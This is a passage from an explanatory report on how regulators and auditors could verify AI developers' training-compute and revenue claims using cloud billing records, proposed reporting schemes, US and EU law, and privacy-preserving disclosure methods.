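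A checker who knows the number of chips can detect exaggerated hours. A site with 20,000 chips can't supply more than 14.4 million accelerator-hours in 30 days, so a claim of 18 million must be false unless the developer had machines elsewhere. The checker could get the number of chips from the manufacturer's delivery records, but manufacturers aren't always independent either. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all took part in the private share sale alongside Anthropic's public offering, according to Asianet Newsable. Counting the chips on site and checking their serial numbers would avoid relying on the manufacturer's records.

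### What signatures and time stamps add

A provider can sign its records so that later changes can be detected. It computes a short digital fingerprint of each file, which would change if even one digit were altered, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has changed it since. ISA 505 mentions digital signatures as one way to establish who sent an electronic reply.

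A signature alone doesn't stop the provider from rewriting its own records, because it still has the key. It could change the June file in December, sign the new version and give it a June date. To rule this out, the provider could send the fingerprint of each day's file to an independent time-stamping service, which would add the date and its own signature. If the provider later changed the file, the new fingerprint wouldn't match the one stamped in June. The service wouldn't need to see the file, so the developer's usage would stay private.

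This is useful because a developer may not know in June which hours it will want to hide. It might learn only in December that a model took more than 10^26 operations, and by then the provider couldn't change the June records without leaving evidence. Providers also have legitimate reasons to correct earlier months. They could add each correction as a new time-stamped entry and keep the original, so a checker could see what changed and ask why.

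Neither a signature nor a time stamp shows that the original entry was true. Wirecard's trustee could have signed and time-stamped every false letter. If a provider's meter recorded 15,000 chips when the developer was using 20,000, the signature on the file would still be valid. Numbering the files would reveal if a day's file was missing, but not if the provider had never metered a machine. To find that machine, a checker would still need the equipment list and the electricity bill.

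## Proposed reporting and audit schemes

A cloud provider has no general duty to tell a government how much computing an AI developer bought. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose requiring providers to identify their largest customers. Heim and colleagues also propose that providers check a developer's statements against the provider's own data. Avellar and Grunewald propose regular reports of how much computing each customer received. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose that banks watch for hidden purchases of AI hardware.

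| Proposal | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Provider to the US Department of Commerce | A very large customer fits a "high-risk" profile | The government orders the provider to pause or end service |
| Heim and colleagues | Developer to provider, then provider to regulator | The developer's statement doesn't fit the provider's data | The regulator investigates, and the provider may limit access |
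| Avellar and Grunewald | Provider to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or an auditor | The calendar: twice a year | BIS investigates and can penalize a violation |
| Wasil and colleagues | Bank to government | A large or unusual purchase of AI hardware | The authors leave enforcement to later work |

Only the scheme proposed by Heim and colleagues starts from a developer's claim about its own computing. The others are designed to identify unknown customers, enforce export controls or find secret data centres, so a regulator would have to adapt them to check such a claim.

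### Identity checks for large customers

Egan and Heim base their scheme on the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. A provider would add up each customer's accelerator-hours and convert them into FLOP. The provider would have to verify the customer's identity before the total reached a threshold set by the government. It would collect proof of incorporation and the names of directors and owners, check them against government registries, and ask what the computing was for.

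They suggest warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP and the imagined developer ran its 20,000 chips at 40 percent utilization, the first warning would come after 72 days and the second after 116. The developer would reach the threshold after 145 days, and the provider would have to cut off access if it hadn't completed its checks by then. A 104-day training run would set off only the first warning.

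In practice the provider would usually know much earlier. Egan and Heim point out that customers who want thousands of chips have to request them in advance and negotiate with a sales team. They also expect most customers to be far below or far above the threshold.

Crossing the threshold would lead to an identity check but not necessarily to a report. The provider would report to the Commerce Department any customer that fit a profile the government considered high-risk. Egan and Heim's examples include companies on American sanctions lists, companies with unclear funding, and requests for far more computing than the leading models need. The provider would also watch for customers whose use didn't match their stated purpose, such as one that claimed to be serving a model but appeared to be training one. A well-known American developer with ordinary orders might fit none of these profiles,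 and the provider would then only keep records on it in case someone needed them.

The threshold counts all of a customer's computing, so it is a poor measure of the compute used to train any one model. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total computing may be two to four times what the final training run uses. A customer that reached 10^26 FLOP might therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This matters little if the threshold only determines whose identity is checked, but a regulator couldn't use the total as the model's training compute.

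Banking history suggests that such a scheme would need real penalties. The US Bank Secrecy Act required banks to report large transactions, but according to Egan and Heim, regulators didn't enforce this between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports. It also led customers to try harder to avoid being reported, for example by splitting a payment to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

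The banking rules are expensive too. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expect their scheme to cost far less because it would affect only a few providers and a few of their customers. That was easier to argue in 2023, when they suggested a threshold at the level of GPT-4 and only a handful of models had reached it. They wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. Without reviews, it would now cover many more companies.

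### Comparing a developer's statement with the provider's data

Heim and colleagues distinguish between record keeping and verification. A provider that only keeps records stores its usage data and hands it over when the law requires. Verification takes more work, because the provider must also analyse the data and compare it with the customer's declarations. For example, if a developer said it had trained several small models, each below the reporting threshold, the provider would check whether the pattern of use better fitted one large model.

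Suppose the imagined developer declares one training run of 104 days on 20,000 chips, or 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider's logs show the same cluster working steadily for 150 days:

20,000 chips × 24 hours × 150 days = 72 million accelerator-hours

At 40 percent utilization, that is 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. If the cluster was training one model the whole time, that model is slightly above the American threshold. The developer could answer that it finished the declared run on day 104 and then started training a second model. Under the proposal, the provider could ask for evidence, much as a bank asks a customer about a suspicious transfer. The provider might look for a pause in the cluster's activity around day 104, although a developer can also pause a single run for repairs. If the provider still had doubts, it would refer the case to the regulator.

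The provider could also act while the regulator was investigating. Heim and colleagues mention stopping one workload, reducing the number of chips, fining the customer and ending its access. They want to keep these decisions separate from verification, because a regulator may have other evidence and may prefer another remedy. Ending access would be a drastic response to a disputed FLOP total. If the developer served its own customers through the same provider, they would lose service too.

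The amount of information the government would receive depends on the version of the scheme. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They also suggest that regulators could ask about particular cases, such as a powerful new model that nobody had reported, and compare this to selective tax audits. However, a regulator would hear nothing if the provider overlooked or ignored a discrepancy. Routine reports would let the regulator look for discrepancies itself, but they would also give it data about many customers who had done nothing wrong.

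Under a simpler rule, applied before training starts, the provider could refuse to supply a very large cluster until the developer proved that it had notified the government. This would prevent some unreported training runs without anyone having to reconstruct them from logs. It wouldn't catch a developer that rented the cluster for inference and later used it for training, so the provider would still have to monitor use.

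Someone would also have to check the providers. Heim and colleagues propose spot checks, a registry of chip sales that would show what equipment each provider owned, and possibly licences that a provider could lose. They consider the incentive to collude on false reports "unusually strong" when the provider and the developer are partners or the same company. Here they suggest rules to keep the two sufficiently independent, and perhaps limits on the partnerships. Such limits would be hard to apply to Anthropic now that Amazon and Google own large stakes in it.

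### Reports of each customer's computing

Avellar and Grunewald's proposal makes the most direct use of billing records. They call it a compute provisioning audit, and the provider would carry out these steps:

1. It collects the logs of which machines it allocated to each customer, along with billing or usage records and any readings of utilization or power.
2. It calculates each customer's FLOP from these records. If it has no measurement of utilization, it can use a standard assumption.
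3. It adds up the customer's jobs and compares the total with the accelerator-hours it billed.
4. It sends the FLOP total and the supporting records to BIS, the US agency that enforces export controls, or to an accredited auditor. It does this twice a year.

Over six 30-day months, the imagined developer would be billed for 86.4 million accelerator-hours. If its jobs added up to 80 million, the missing 7 percent might be idle time. If they added up to only 50 million, the provider would have to find out what happened to the other 36.4 million. This comparison could reveal a job that the provider had left out by mistake. But both totals come from the provider, so a dishonest provider could alter both to match.

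The resulting report would give the developer's compute use for the half-year as 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 40 percent utilization. It couldn't disprove the developer's claim to have trained a model with 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, because the rest might have gone to inference. Timing could also cause confusion. If the 104-day run began on 1 May, about 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP would appear in the report for the first half of the year and about 3.0 × 10^25 in the next.

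Avellar and Grunewald designed their audits for export controls. They imagine that BIS might let foreign cloud companies buy American chips only if they cap the computing they supply to some customers. BIS would need each customer's total to enforce that cap. To check a developer's claim about a model, an auditor would also need the developer's own statement, a list of its accounts with every provider, and a breakdown of its computing hours by model.

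The audits might not cover the leading developers, because Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting them to heavy users in countries with a high risk of prohibited use. To check OpenAI or Anthropic, a regulator would have to extend the audits to American companies that rent from American providers.

Avellar and Grunewald rate each of their methods on three scales:

| Scale | Rating | What the rating means |
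|---|---|---|
| Maturity | Novel | Nobody uses the method yet for export controls or in other verification systems |
| Effectiveness | Medium | It provides meaningful assurance, but a sophisticated actor could evade it |
| Access required | Relatively invasive | It needs limited or remote access to a company's facilities or systems |

They rate physical inspections as highly effective at establishing where chips are, but invasive. They rate checks of whether a customer's line of business fits its declared use as less invasive than the audits, but low in effectiveness.

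The ratings are based on judgement rather than tests, and they assume that the opponents are state-linked groups, companies that hide behind shell companies, or brokers who sell to forbidden buyers. A famous developer that understated its training compute would be much easier to identify than these opponents, but its provider might be more willing to help it. The rating of "medium" is therefore weak evidence of how well the audits would work against such a developer.

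The proposed "audit" is less independent than the word suggests, because the provider does the calculations itself. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit independent auditors, but no accreditation system exists, and BIS has little capacity to check the reports itself. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave it short of resources. They believe the methods in their paper could be in place within about a year, partly because companies would do most of the work. They also say that BIS should investigate suspicious results and act only if it confirms a violation.

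### Bank reports and customs records

Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to detect violations of international agreements that might limit the size of training runs or data centres. One is financial intelligence. Governments could require banks to report large or unusual purchases of specialized AI hardware and to monitor payments to known chip manufacturers. Investigators would then compare the payments with customs records.

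Their main precedent is the suspicious activity report. When an American bank suspects that a transaction involves a crime, it files a report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury. The bank doesn't have to prove anything, because investigators can combine its report with other evidence. Wasil and colleagues describe a case from the early 2010s in which one such report led investigators to discover an international bribery scheme, arrest several people and seize more than $100 million.

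A similar system could work well for detecting secret purchases of chips. Suppose a trading company with little previous business pays a server builder $800 million, enough for 20,000 chips and their servers. The bank reports the payment because it is oddly large for that buyer, which the bank can tell without knowing anything about AI models. Customs records show 2,500 eight-chip machines arriving in a country whose declared data centres have ordered only 1,000. The other 1,500 machines contain 12,000 unexplained chips, so investigators know where to start looking.

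The method is much less useful for measuring training compute. When a well-known developer pays a cloud company $30 million, the bank has no reason to be suspicious, and its record wouldn't show what the computing was for. Customs records wouldn't help either, because no equipment crosses a border when a developer rents more machines in an existing data centre.

Buyers can also avoid suspicion by using shell companies, as Wasil and colleagues warn. If 40 shell companies each bought $20 million worth of servers, each payment would stand out much less than a single payment of $800 million. Buying domestically made chips would keep the purchases out of the customs data. The bank reports would then be useful only if investigators could discover that the 40 companies had the same owner.

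### What the US government has tried

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, was the broadest American attempt to collect this kind of information. According to Heim and colleagues, it required developers to report the training of large models, the total compute used, the measures protecting the models from theft, and the results of safety tests. Cloud providers had to report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The order set out no method for verifying developers' reports, and Heim and colleagues suggested extending KYC checks to American customers so that providers' records could be used for this. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

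In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers. According to National Law Review, they would also have had to report any foreign person they knew to be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* adds that the proposal included internal and third-party audits and civil and criminal penalties.

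Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) notes that the proposed rule implemented both Biden's order and a January 2021 order, from the end of Trump's first term, on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. The Commerce Department might therefore still be able to adopt the identity checks under the earlier order. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, which is probably still its status. Even if adopted, the rule would not apply to American developers.

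Congress has focused on Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips, issue licences for it and impose penalties. The bill would not itself create a reporting scheme.

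The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first. Lawmakers may instead put similar restrictions into the annual defence bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one text in circulation would permanently ban China's remote access to the most advanced chips.

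### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS acted without the new law, releasing an interim rule on chips in foreign data centres on 16 November 2026. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast chips can calculate.

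The threshold in the BIS rule on remote access to US AI chips abroad is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. At 40 percent utilization, 750 H100s perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations in a year with 16-bit arithmetic, slightly less than the European threshold for systemic risk. The rule therefore covers customers with far too little compute to train a model with more than 10^26 operations in a reasonable time.

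Under the rule, the data centre checks who owns its customers, and the chip exporter obtains and keeps evidence of those checks. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before the sale. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says that data centres already providing this much computing to the listed companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence. They don't need a licence for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, but they must report using the exception.

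All of this concerns ownership and capacity, so a data centre could apparently comply without calculating how much computing a customer had used or what it had trained. But Avellar and Grunewald wrote before the rule, when export controls didn't directly cover cloud access. Their audits now have a clearer purpose. A data centre's allocation logs could show whether a Chinese customer had access to more than 750 H100s. An auditor wouldn't need to know how heavily the chips were used, because the limit applies to their maximum speed.

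The rule's legal position is less certain. It takes effect when the government publishes it in the Federal Register, which National Law Review expected on 19 November, but the Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that it took effect at once. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously said export controls did not apply to providing computing power. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed the additional authority. A company challenging the rule in court could cite both facts.

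The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how the US government can use a supplier's records without a regular reporting scheme. American officials suspect that Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. According to The Korea Times, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Lau and colleagues report that the department didn't put the company on its export blacklist until 23 November 2026. Regular reports might have alerted officials sooner, but they wouldn't necessarily have shortened the investigation.

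NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia will no longer sell AI chips to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. To enforce this limit, Nvidia would have to examine the buyers' customer records or take their word for it. A buyer could also meet the limit by adding non-Chinese customers, without renting fewer GPUs to Chinese ones.

### Outside audits of developers

Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also calls for outside auditors. It is unclear whether either would require auditors to examine compute or revenue records. An auditor checking whether a developer follows its own safety framework can do much of the work with test results, internal documents and interviews. Compute records would matter if, for example, the framework required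 new safety tests each time training compute rose by a certain amount. The auditor would then need a reliable total of the compute used in training to tell whether the developer had run the tests on time.

The Illinois audits also can't catch a developer that wrongly claims to be too small for the law. If a company reported $475 million in revenue when the correct figure was $550 million, or wrongly reported that its largest model used just under 10^26 operations, it wouldn't count as a large developer and wouldn't have to hire an auditor. Someone else would have to notice the error, such as the state's attorney general or a cloud provider with a duty to report.

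Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, to require audits of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. An auditor might want to know how much of a developer's computing went into this work. Cloud bills would show the total computing available, but the auditor would need the developer's own logs to see how much its AI systems had used for research.

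## Confidentiality and legal access to the records

All of these schemes depend on records that developers and their suppliers normally keep secret for commercial reasons. Some of the records also contain information about private individuals.

### What a detailed bill would expose

A competitor that obtained the imagined developer's usage export would see 2,500 eight-chip machines start work on 1 May and stop on 12 August. From this it could estimate that the developer had trained a model with about 7 × 10^25 FLOP and would probably release it within months. If the developer labelled its machines by project, the export might also include the names of unannounced products. The region and machine codes would give a thief some idea of where to look for the model's parameters.

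The price is sensitive for the provider too. If other customers learned that the developer paid $2 an hour instead of the published $3, they would ask for the same discount. Revenue records are also sensitive because a marketplace statement can name the developer's customers. A rival that obtained Anthropic's list could identify the five customers that provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue and approach them first.

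A company can leave major figures out of even a public filing. The 26 October version of Anthropic's prospectus listed when its computing commitments were due, some by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, but gave no total. IBTimes UK called the figure "redacted". Augment found that the whole table of obligations had been blank since the first confidential draft in June, and that Anthropic filled it in on 2 November with a total of $895.4 billion. The table's categories had changed between drafts, so the company may simply not have finished its calculations.

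Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion total in the 10 November filing is due in the year to September 2027. At $3 an hour each, that would pay for about 2.7 million H100s running all year, though some of the money will go on other infrastructure. Tom's Hardware notes that the October filing didn't give Anthropic's capacity in gigawatts, which would have allowed a better estimate.

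A supplier can also reveal information its customer would rather keep private. SpaceX disclosed its $1.25 billion monthly contract with Anthropic five months before Anthropic published a prospectus. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), the filing also showed that capacity would increase during May and June at a reduced fee, so competitors learned the timing as well as the price.

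American securities rules let a company remove passages from a contract it has to publish if they are immaterial and the company treats them as confidential. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI and its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta both begin with a notice that passages have been removed for these reasons.

### Consent, contracts, regulators and courts

The easiest way to get the records is with the developer's consent. The developer can hand over its usage export, or authorize the provider to send the records directly to the checker, which prevents the developer from editing them. European payment law also lets an account holder authorize a licensed company to read its bank account data. But a developer can refuse, or share one account and not mention another.

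A contract can give an investor or business partner the right to inspect records, but contracts between cloud providers and developers can also make outside checks harder. Under its agreement with OpenAI, CoreWeave generally needs written consent before it shares OpenAI's confidential information, which probably includes its bills, with anyone else. If a government agency demands data that OpenAI has stored on CoreWeave's machines, CoreWeave must warn OpenAI first and help it seek a protective order, a court order that can limit who sees the data.

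The agreement also limits when CoreWeave can suspend OpenAI's service. It can do so to obey a court order or a regulator's binding demand, but not because it doubts a customer's FLOP figure. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers limit a developer's computing during an investigation. Under a contract like this one, a provider would probably need an order from the regulator, or a new law that overrides the contract, to do that.

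A regulator can demand records without anyone's consent if a statute gives it the power. American agencies often use administrative subpoenas, which they issue themselves and ask a court to enforce if the recipient refuses. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court set a low bar for enforcement. The agency must have authority over the matter, and its demand must be reasonably specific and seek relevant records. Once an agency has the records, journalists and competitors can request them under the Freedom of Information Act, and the developer would have to rely on that law's exemption for confidential business information.

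Courts can also order disclosure in a lawsuit or a criminal investigation. For example, investors who accuse a developer of inflating its revenue could subpoena its payment processor. A judge can allow only the lawyers and their experts to see the records. Court-ordered disclosure can produce very detailed evidence, but only after a dispute has begun, so it can't replace routine checks.

### American privacy law

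The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Under the third-party doctrine, the amendment generally doesn't protect information that a person or company has voluntarily given to a third party. The Supreme Court applied this rule to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

The court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The government had obtained months of a suspect's location records from phone companies without a warrant. The court ruled that it needed one, because such records reveal a person's movements in detail and people can hardly avoid creating them. The court left the two earlier decisions in place.

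A developer could argue that hourly logs of thousands of machines reveal its research in detail, as the phone location records in *Carpenter* revealed a person's movements. This argument seems weak, because *Carpenter* was about an individual, and a company that rents chips knows that the provider meters them. The Supreme Court also said in *Morton Salt* that companies don't have the same right to privacy as individuals.

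Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, applies this case law to cloud providers and distinguishes usage records from the customer's own content. Lu expects that payment details and "compute purchased, usage logs, or resource provisioning details" would fall outside the Fourth Amendment, because providers already use them for ordinary business. Encrypted training data and models would probably remain protected.

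Lu argues for protecting content partly on technical grounds. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys and offer "confidential computing", which uses special hardware to prevent even the provider from reading data while a chip processes it. Lu compares this to locking a container. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in code or a foreign language, which doesn't create a right to privacy. The Supreme Court hasn't settled the question.

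The Fourth Amendment applies to a private company only when it acts for the government. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse, in which appeals courts held that a legal duty to report known images didn't make an internet company a government agent, because no law forced it to search for them. By the same reasoning, the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to make providers report foreign training runs they knew about probably wouldn't have made them government agents, but a law requiring them to inspect customers' training data might.

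Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has looked at. Lu warns that automatic workload classification could raise a similar problem if software flagged a training run and officials then examined the underlying data without a warrant.

Lu also considers the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts usually allow laws that require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts if the burden is reasonable. Lu thinks this would cover a report of when a training run took place and how much computing it used. Courts might be stricter about requiring a provider to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks, because that is an opinion. Lu argues that forcing a provider to build a way around its encryption would probably be unconstitutional, though some scholars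 disagree because they see encryption software as a tool rather than speech.

This is good support for reporting accelerator-hours, but weaker support for reporting how a customer used them. A provider that classifies a workload from power readings is estimating, and a court might not treat the word "training" in the provider's report as a plain fact. Lu accepts that limiting reports to simple usage data makes them less useful to regulators.

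#### The Stored Communications Act

The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 may be a bigger obstacle than the Constitution. It covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, which seems to include cloud providers that rent out accelerators. These companies can't voluntarily give the government a customer's records, even records that don't include the contents of communications, unless the customer consents or another exception applies. They can give non-content records to a private auditor if their contracts allow it.

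| Information the government wants | What it generally needs without the customer's consent |
|---|---|
| Name, address, times and length of sessions, type of service, means of payment | A subpoena, which can be an administrative one |
| Other records about the customer | A court order based on specific facts that make the records relevant to a criminal investigation, or a warrant |
| Content, such as code and training data | In practice, a warrant |

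It isn't clear which row accelerator-hours belong in. An agency could argue that they count as the length of a session, but chip readings and network layouts almost certainly fall in the second row. A regulator checking a FLOP claim in a civil case might therefore be unable to get those readings and layouts from the provider. It could still demand the developer's own copies, because the Act restricts only the provider. A law requiring routine reports from providers could avoid the problem with an explicit exception.

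#### The Right to Financial Privacy Act

Congress passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act in 1978 in response to *Miller*. Under the Act, a federal agency that wants a customer's bank records needs the customer's permission, a subpoena, a warrant or a formal written request, and usually has to give the customer a chance to object. But the Act defines a customer as an individual or a partnership of up to five individuals, so it doesn't protect the bank accounts of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

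The federal Right to Financial Privacy Act protects people who pay for a chatbot, though a bank can disclose a total that doesn't identify any of them. The Act covers banks and card issuers, but probably not a payment processor that is neither. It doesn't bind the states. California's Supreme Court extended the state constitution's protection to bank records in *Burrows v. Superior Court* (1974), which could matter if the state's attorney general investigated a developer under Senate Bill 53.

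### The European Commission's powers

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model (the company that develops it or has it developed, not the cloud company) for its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. The documentation must include the training time and the amount of compute used for training. The Commission could therefore ask a developer for its cloud invoices if it doubted the reported compute.

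Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses to provide information or provides information that is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent of 2025 revenue would be about $138 million. The three American state laws contain no penalty this clear for a false FLOP total.

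Article 91 doesn't give the Commission power to demand the same records from the developer's cloud provider or payment processor. Amazon, for example, has to answer questions about general-purpose models it develops itself, but apparently not about what Anthropic pays for its cloud services. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, goes further and lets the Commission question other businesses that may know about a suspected violation. Under the AI Act, the Commission would have to ask the developer to obtain a statement from its cloud provider, or rely on the provider to cooperate voluntarily.

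Article 92 also lets the Commission evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to it, including its source code. An expert might be able to estimate training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. But Article 92 doesn't provide access to a supplier's accounts.

European data-protection law applies to information about people, not companies. An employee's name or IP address in a usage file is personal data, and so is a subscriber's card payment, but a record in the same file that the company used 14.4 million accelerator-hours is not. Whoever shares personal data needs a legal basis and should share no more than the check requires. The law normally still applies if subscribers' names are replaced with codes, but it doesn't apply to a total from which nobody could identify a person.

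The General Data Protection Regulation also restricts transfers to other countries. A subpoena from an American agency doesn't by itself entitle a company to hand over European customers' payment records. For most revenue checks, the company could avoid the problem by sending only the total.

### Ways to disclose less

A checker who only wants to know whether a developer passed a threshold doesn't need 1.8 million rows of usage data. The checker can find this out in several ways that keep most of the record private.

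| Method | What the verifier learns | Whom it must still trust | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no statement | Whether the total passed a threshold | The record holder | No public example for training compute |
| Range | The approximate total | The record holder | Anthropic gives a range for some future commitments, but not for metered hours |
| Auditor who reports only the result | The auditor's conclusion | The auditor and the record holder | Routine for revenue; no public example for training compute |
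| Joint sum | The total across providers, or only whether it passed a threshold | Every provider to enter its true figure, and enough of them not to collude | Pay statistics; no public example for cloud records |
| DECO | Whether a statement about data on a website is true | The website | Prototypes with other kinds of data |
| TLSNotary | The parts of a web page that the user reveals | The website, and a notary if the verifier wasn't involved at the time | Working open-source software; no public example for developers' cloud bills |

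The threshold determines what a yes-or-no statement can establish. If the provider confirmed that the imagined developer had used fewer than 27 million accelerator-hours, the developer couldn't have performed 10^26 operations on that provider's machines, even with the chips running at full speed. A higher total wouldn't show whether it had reached 10^26. The checker should also have to choose its questions in advance, because someone who could keep asking about new thresholds would need only 20 answers to narrow a total between zero and 100 million hours down to a range of about 100 hours.

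A range gives more information but can still leave the result uncertain. If the provider reported between 40 and 60 million hours, the developer's training compute would be at most 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilization but could reach 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed. Anthropic's prospectus gives a range for commitments without fixed dollar amounts because the payments are uncertain, not to protect a figure the company already knows.

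An auditor can check a more complicated figure without publishing the records behind it. Augment explains that Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of consumption-based fees by 13 and adding monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. Suppose the imagined developer used this formula, and the records showed $30 million of consumption-based fees and $17.5 million of monthly subscriptions:

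$30 million × 13 + $17.5 million × 12 = $600 million

An auditor could confirm a developer's run rate without revealing how much came from each source. To confirm computing use, the auditor would need to see the metering records but would report only the hours. Cloud companies already hire auditors to examine their security and billing controls, so existing auditors could do this work. The public would still have to trust that the auditor had asked for the right records and hadn't favoured the company that paid it.

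#### Adding hours without sharing them

When a developer uses several providers, they can calculate its total without showing one another their figures. Suppose providers A, B and C supplied 30, 25 and 20 million hours. Each splits its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends the others to the other two providers:

| Millions of hours | Number for A | Number for B | Number for C |
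|---|---|---|---|
| A's 30 | 12 | −45 | 63 |
| B's 25 | 70 | −8 | −37 |
| C's 20 | −31 | 90 | −39 |
| Sum that each provider publishes | 51 | 37 | −13 |

The three published sums add up to 75 million hours, the correct total. At 40 percent utilization, that is 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, though no provider supplied more than 4.3 × 10^25. Real systems choose the numbers so that nobody can learn anything about the original from a single one.

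If three cloud providers compute a total without sharing their individual figures and then publish it, any two could combine their own figures and subtract them from the total to find the third's. If only two providers took part, each could do this alone. A longer calculation can avoid this by revealing only whether the total is above a threshold. Employers in Boston have used similar methods to calculate pay gaps without sharing their payrolls. For cloud records, the providers would also have to agree on which accounts belong to the same developer, and the calculation would not prevent a provider from entering a false number.

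#### Proofs about a billing website

DECO and TLSNotary let a developer prove facts about its bill without its provider's help. DECO is a protocol that researchers at Cornell University published in 2020, and TLSNotary is an open-source project that began in 2013. Both rely on TLS, the encryption that protects most websites.

A screenshot or saved copy of a billing page isn't proof, because the developer could have edited it. TLS doesn't solve this by itself, since the browser and the website share the same secret keys and the developer could use them to fabricate a page. DECO and TLSNotary prevent this in three steps:

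1. The developer logs in to the billing site, but the verifier holds part of the browser's keys. The two must work together to exchange messages with the site, and the verifier doesn't see the password.
2. The developer receives the encrypted page and commits to it, so that it can't change the page later.
3. The developer proves a statement about the page or reveals a chosen part of it.

DECO's last step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer could prove that the hours in a certain field were above 40 million while hiding the exact number and the price. TLSNotary usually lets the user reveal some parts of a page and black out the rest. If the verifier can't take part, an independent notary can take its place and sign the result, but the notary and the developer could then collude.

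The DECO paper reports tests on stock prices and on proving someone's age from a university's website. Proving a monthly total of accelerator-hours from a web page would be a similar task. Proving the contents of a usage export with 1.8 million rows would be much harder, because the joint calculation is far slower than ordinary browsing. If the provider signed the export, the developer could make a zero-knowledge proof about the signed file without DECO or TLSNotary.

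Like metering records, these proofs are better evidence of a minimum than of a maximum, because a developer that wants to appear below a threshold could give a valid proof about a small account and leave out a larger one.

A proof also can't supply information that the billing page lacks. If the page doesn't separate training from inference, a developer can prove its total hours but not how many went into a particular model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the verification of computing workloads among the field's unsolved problems.
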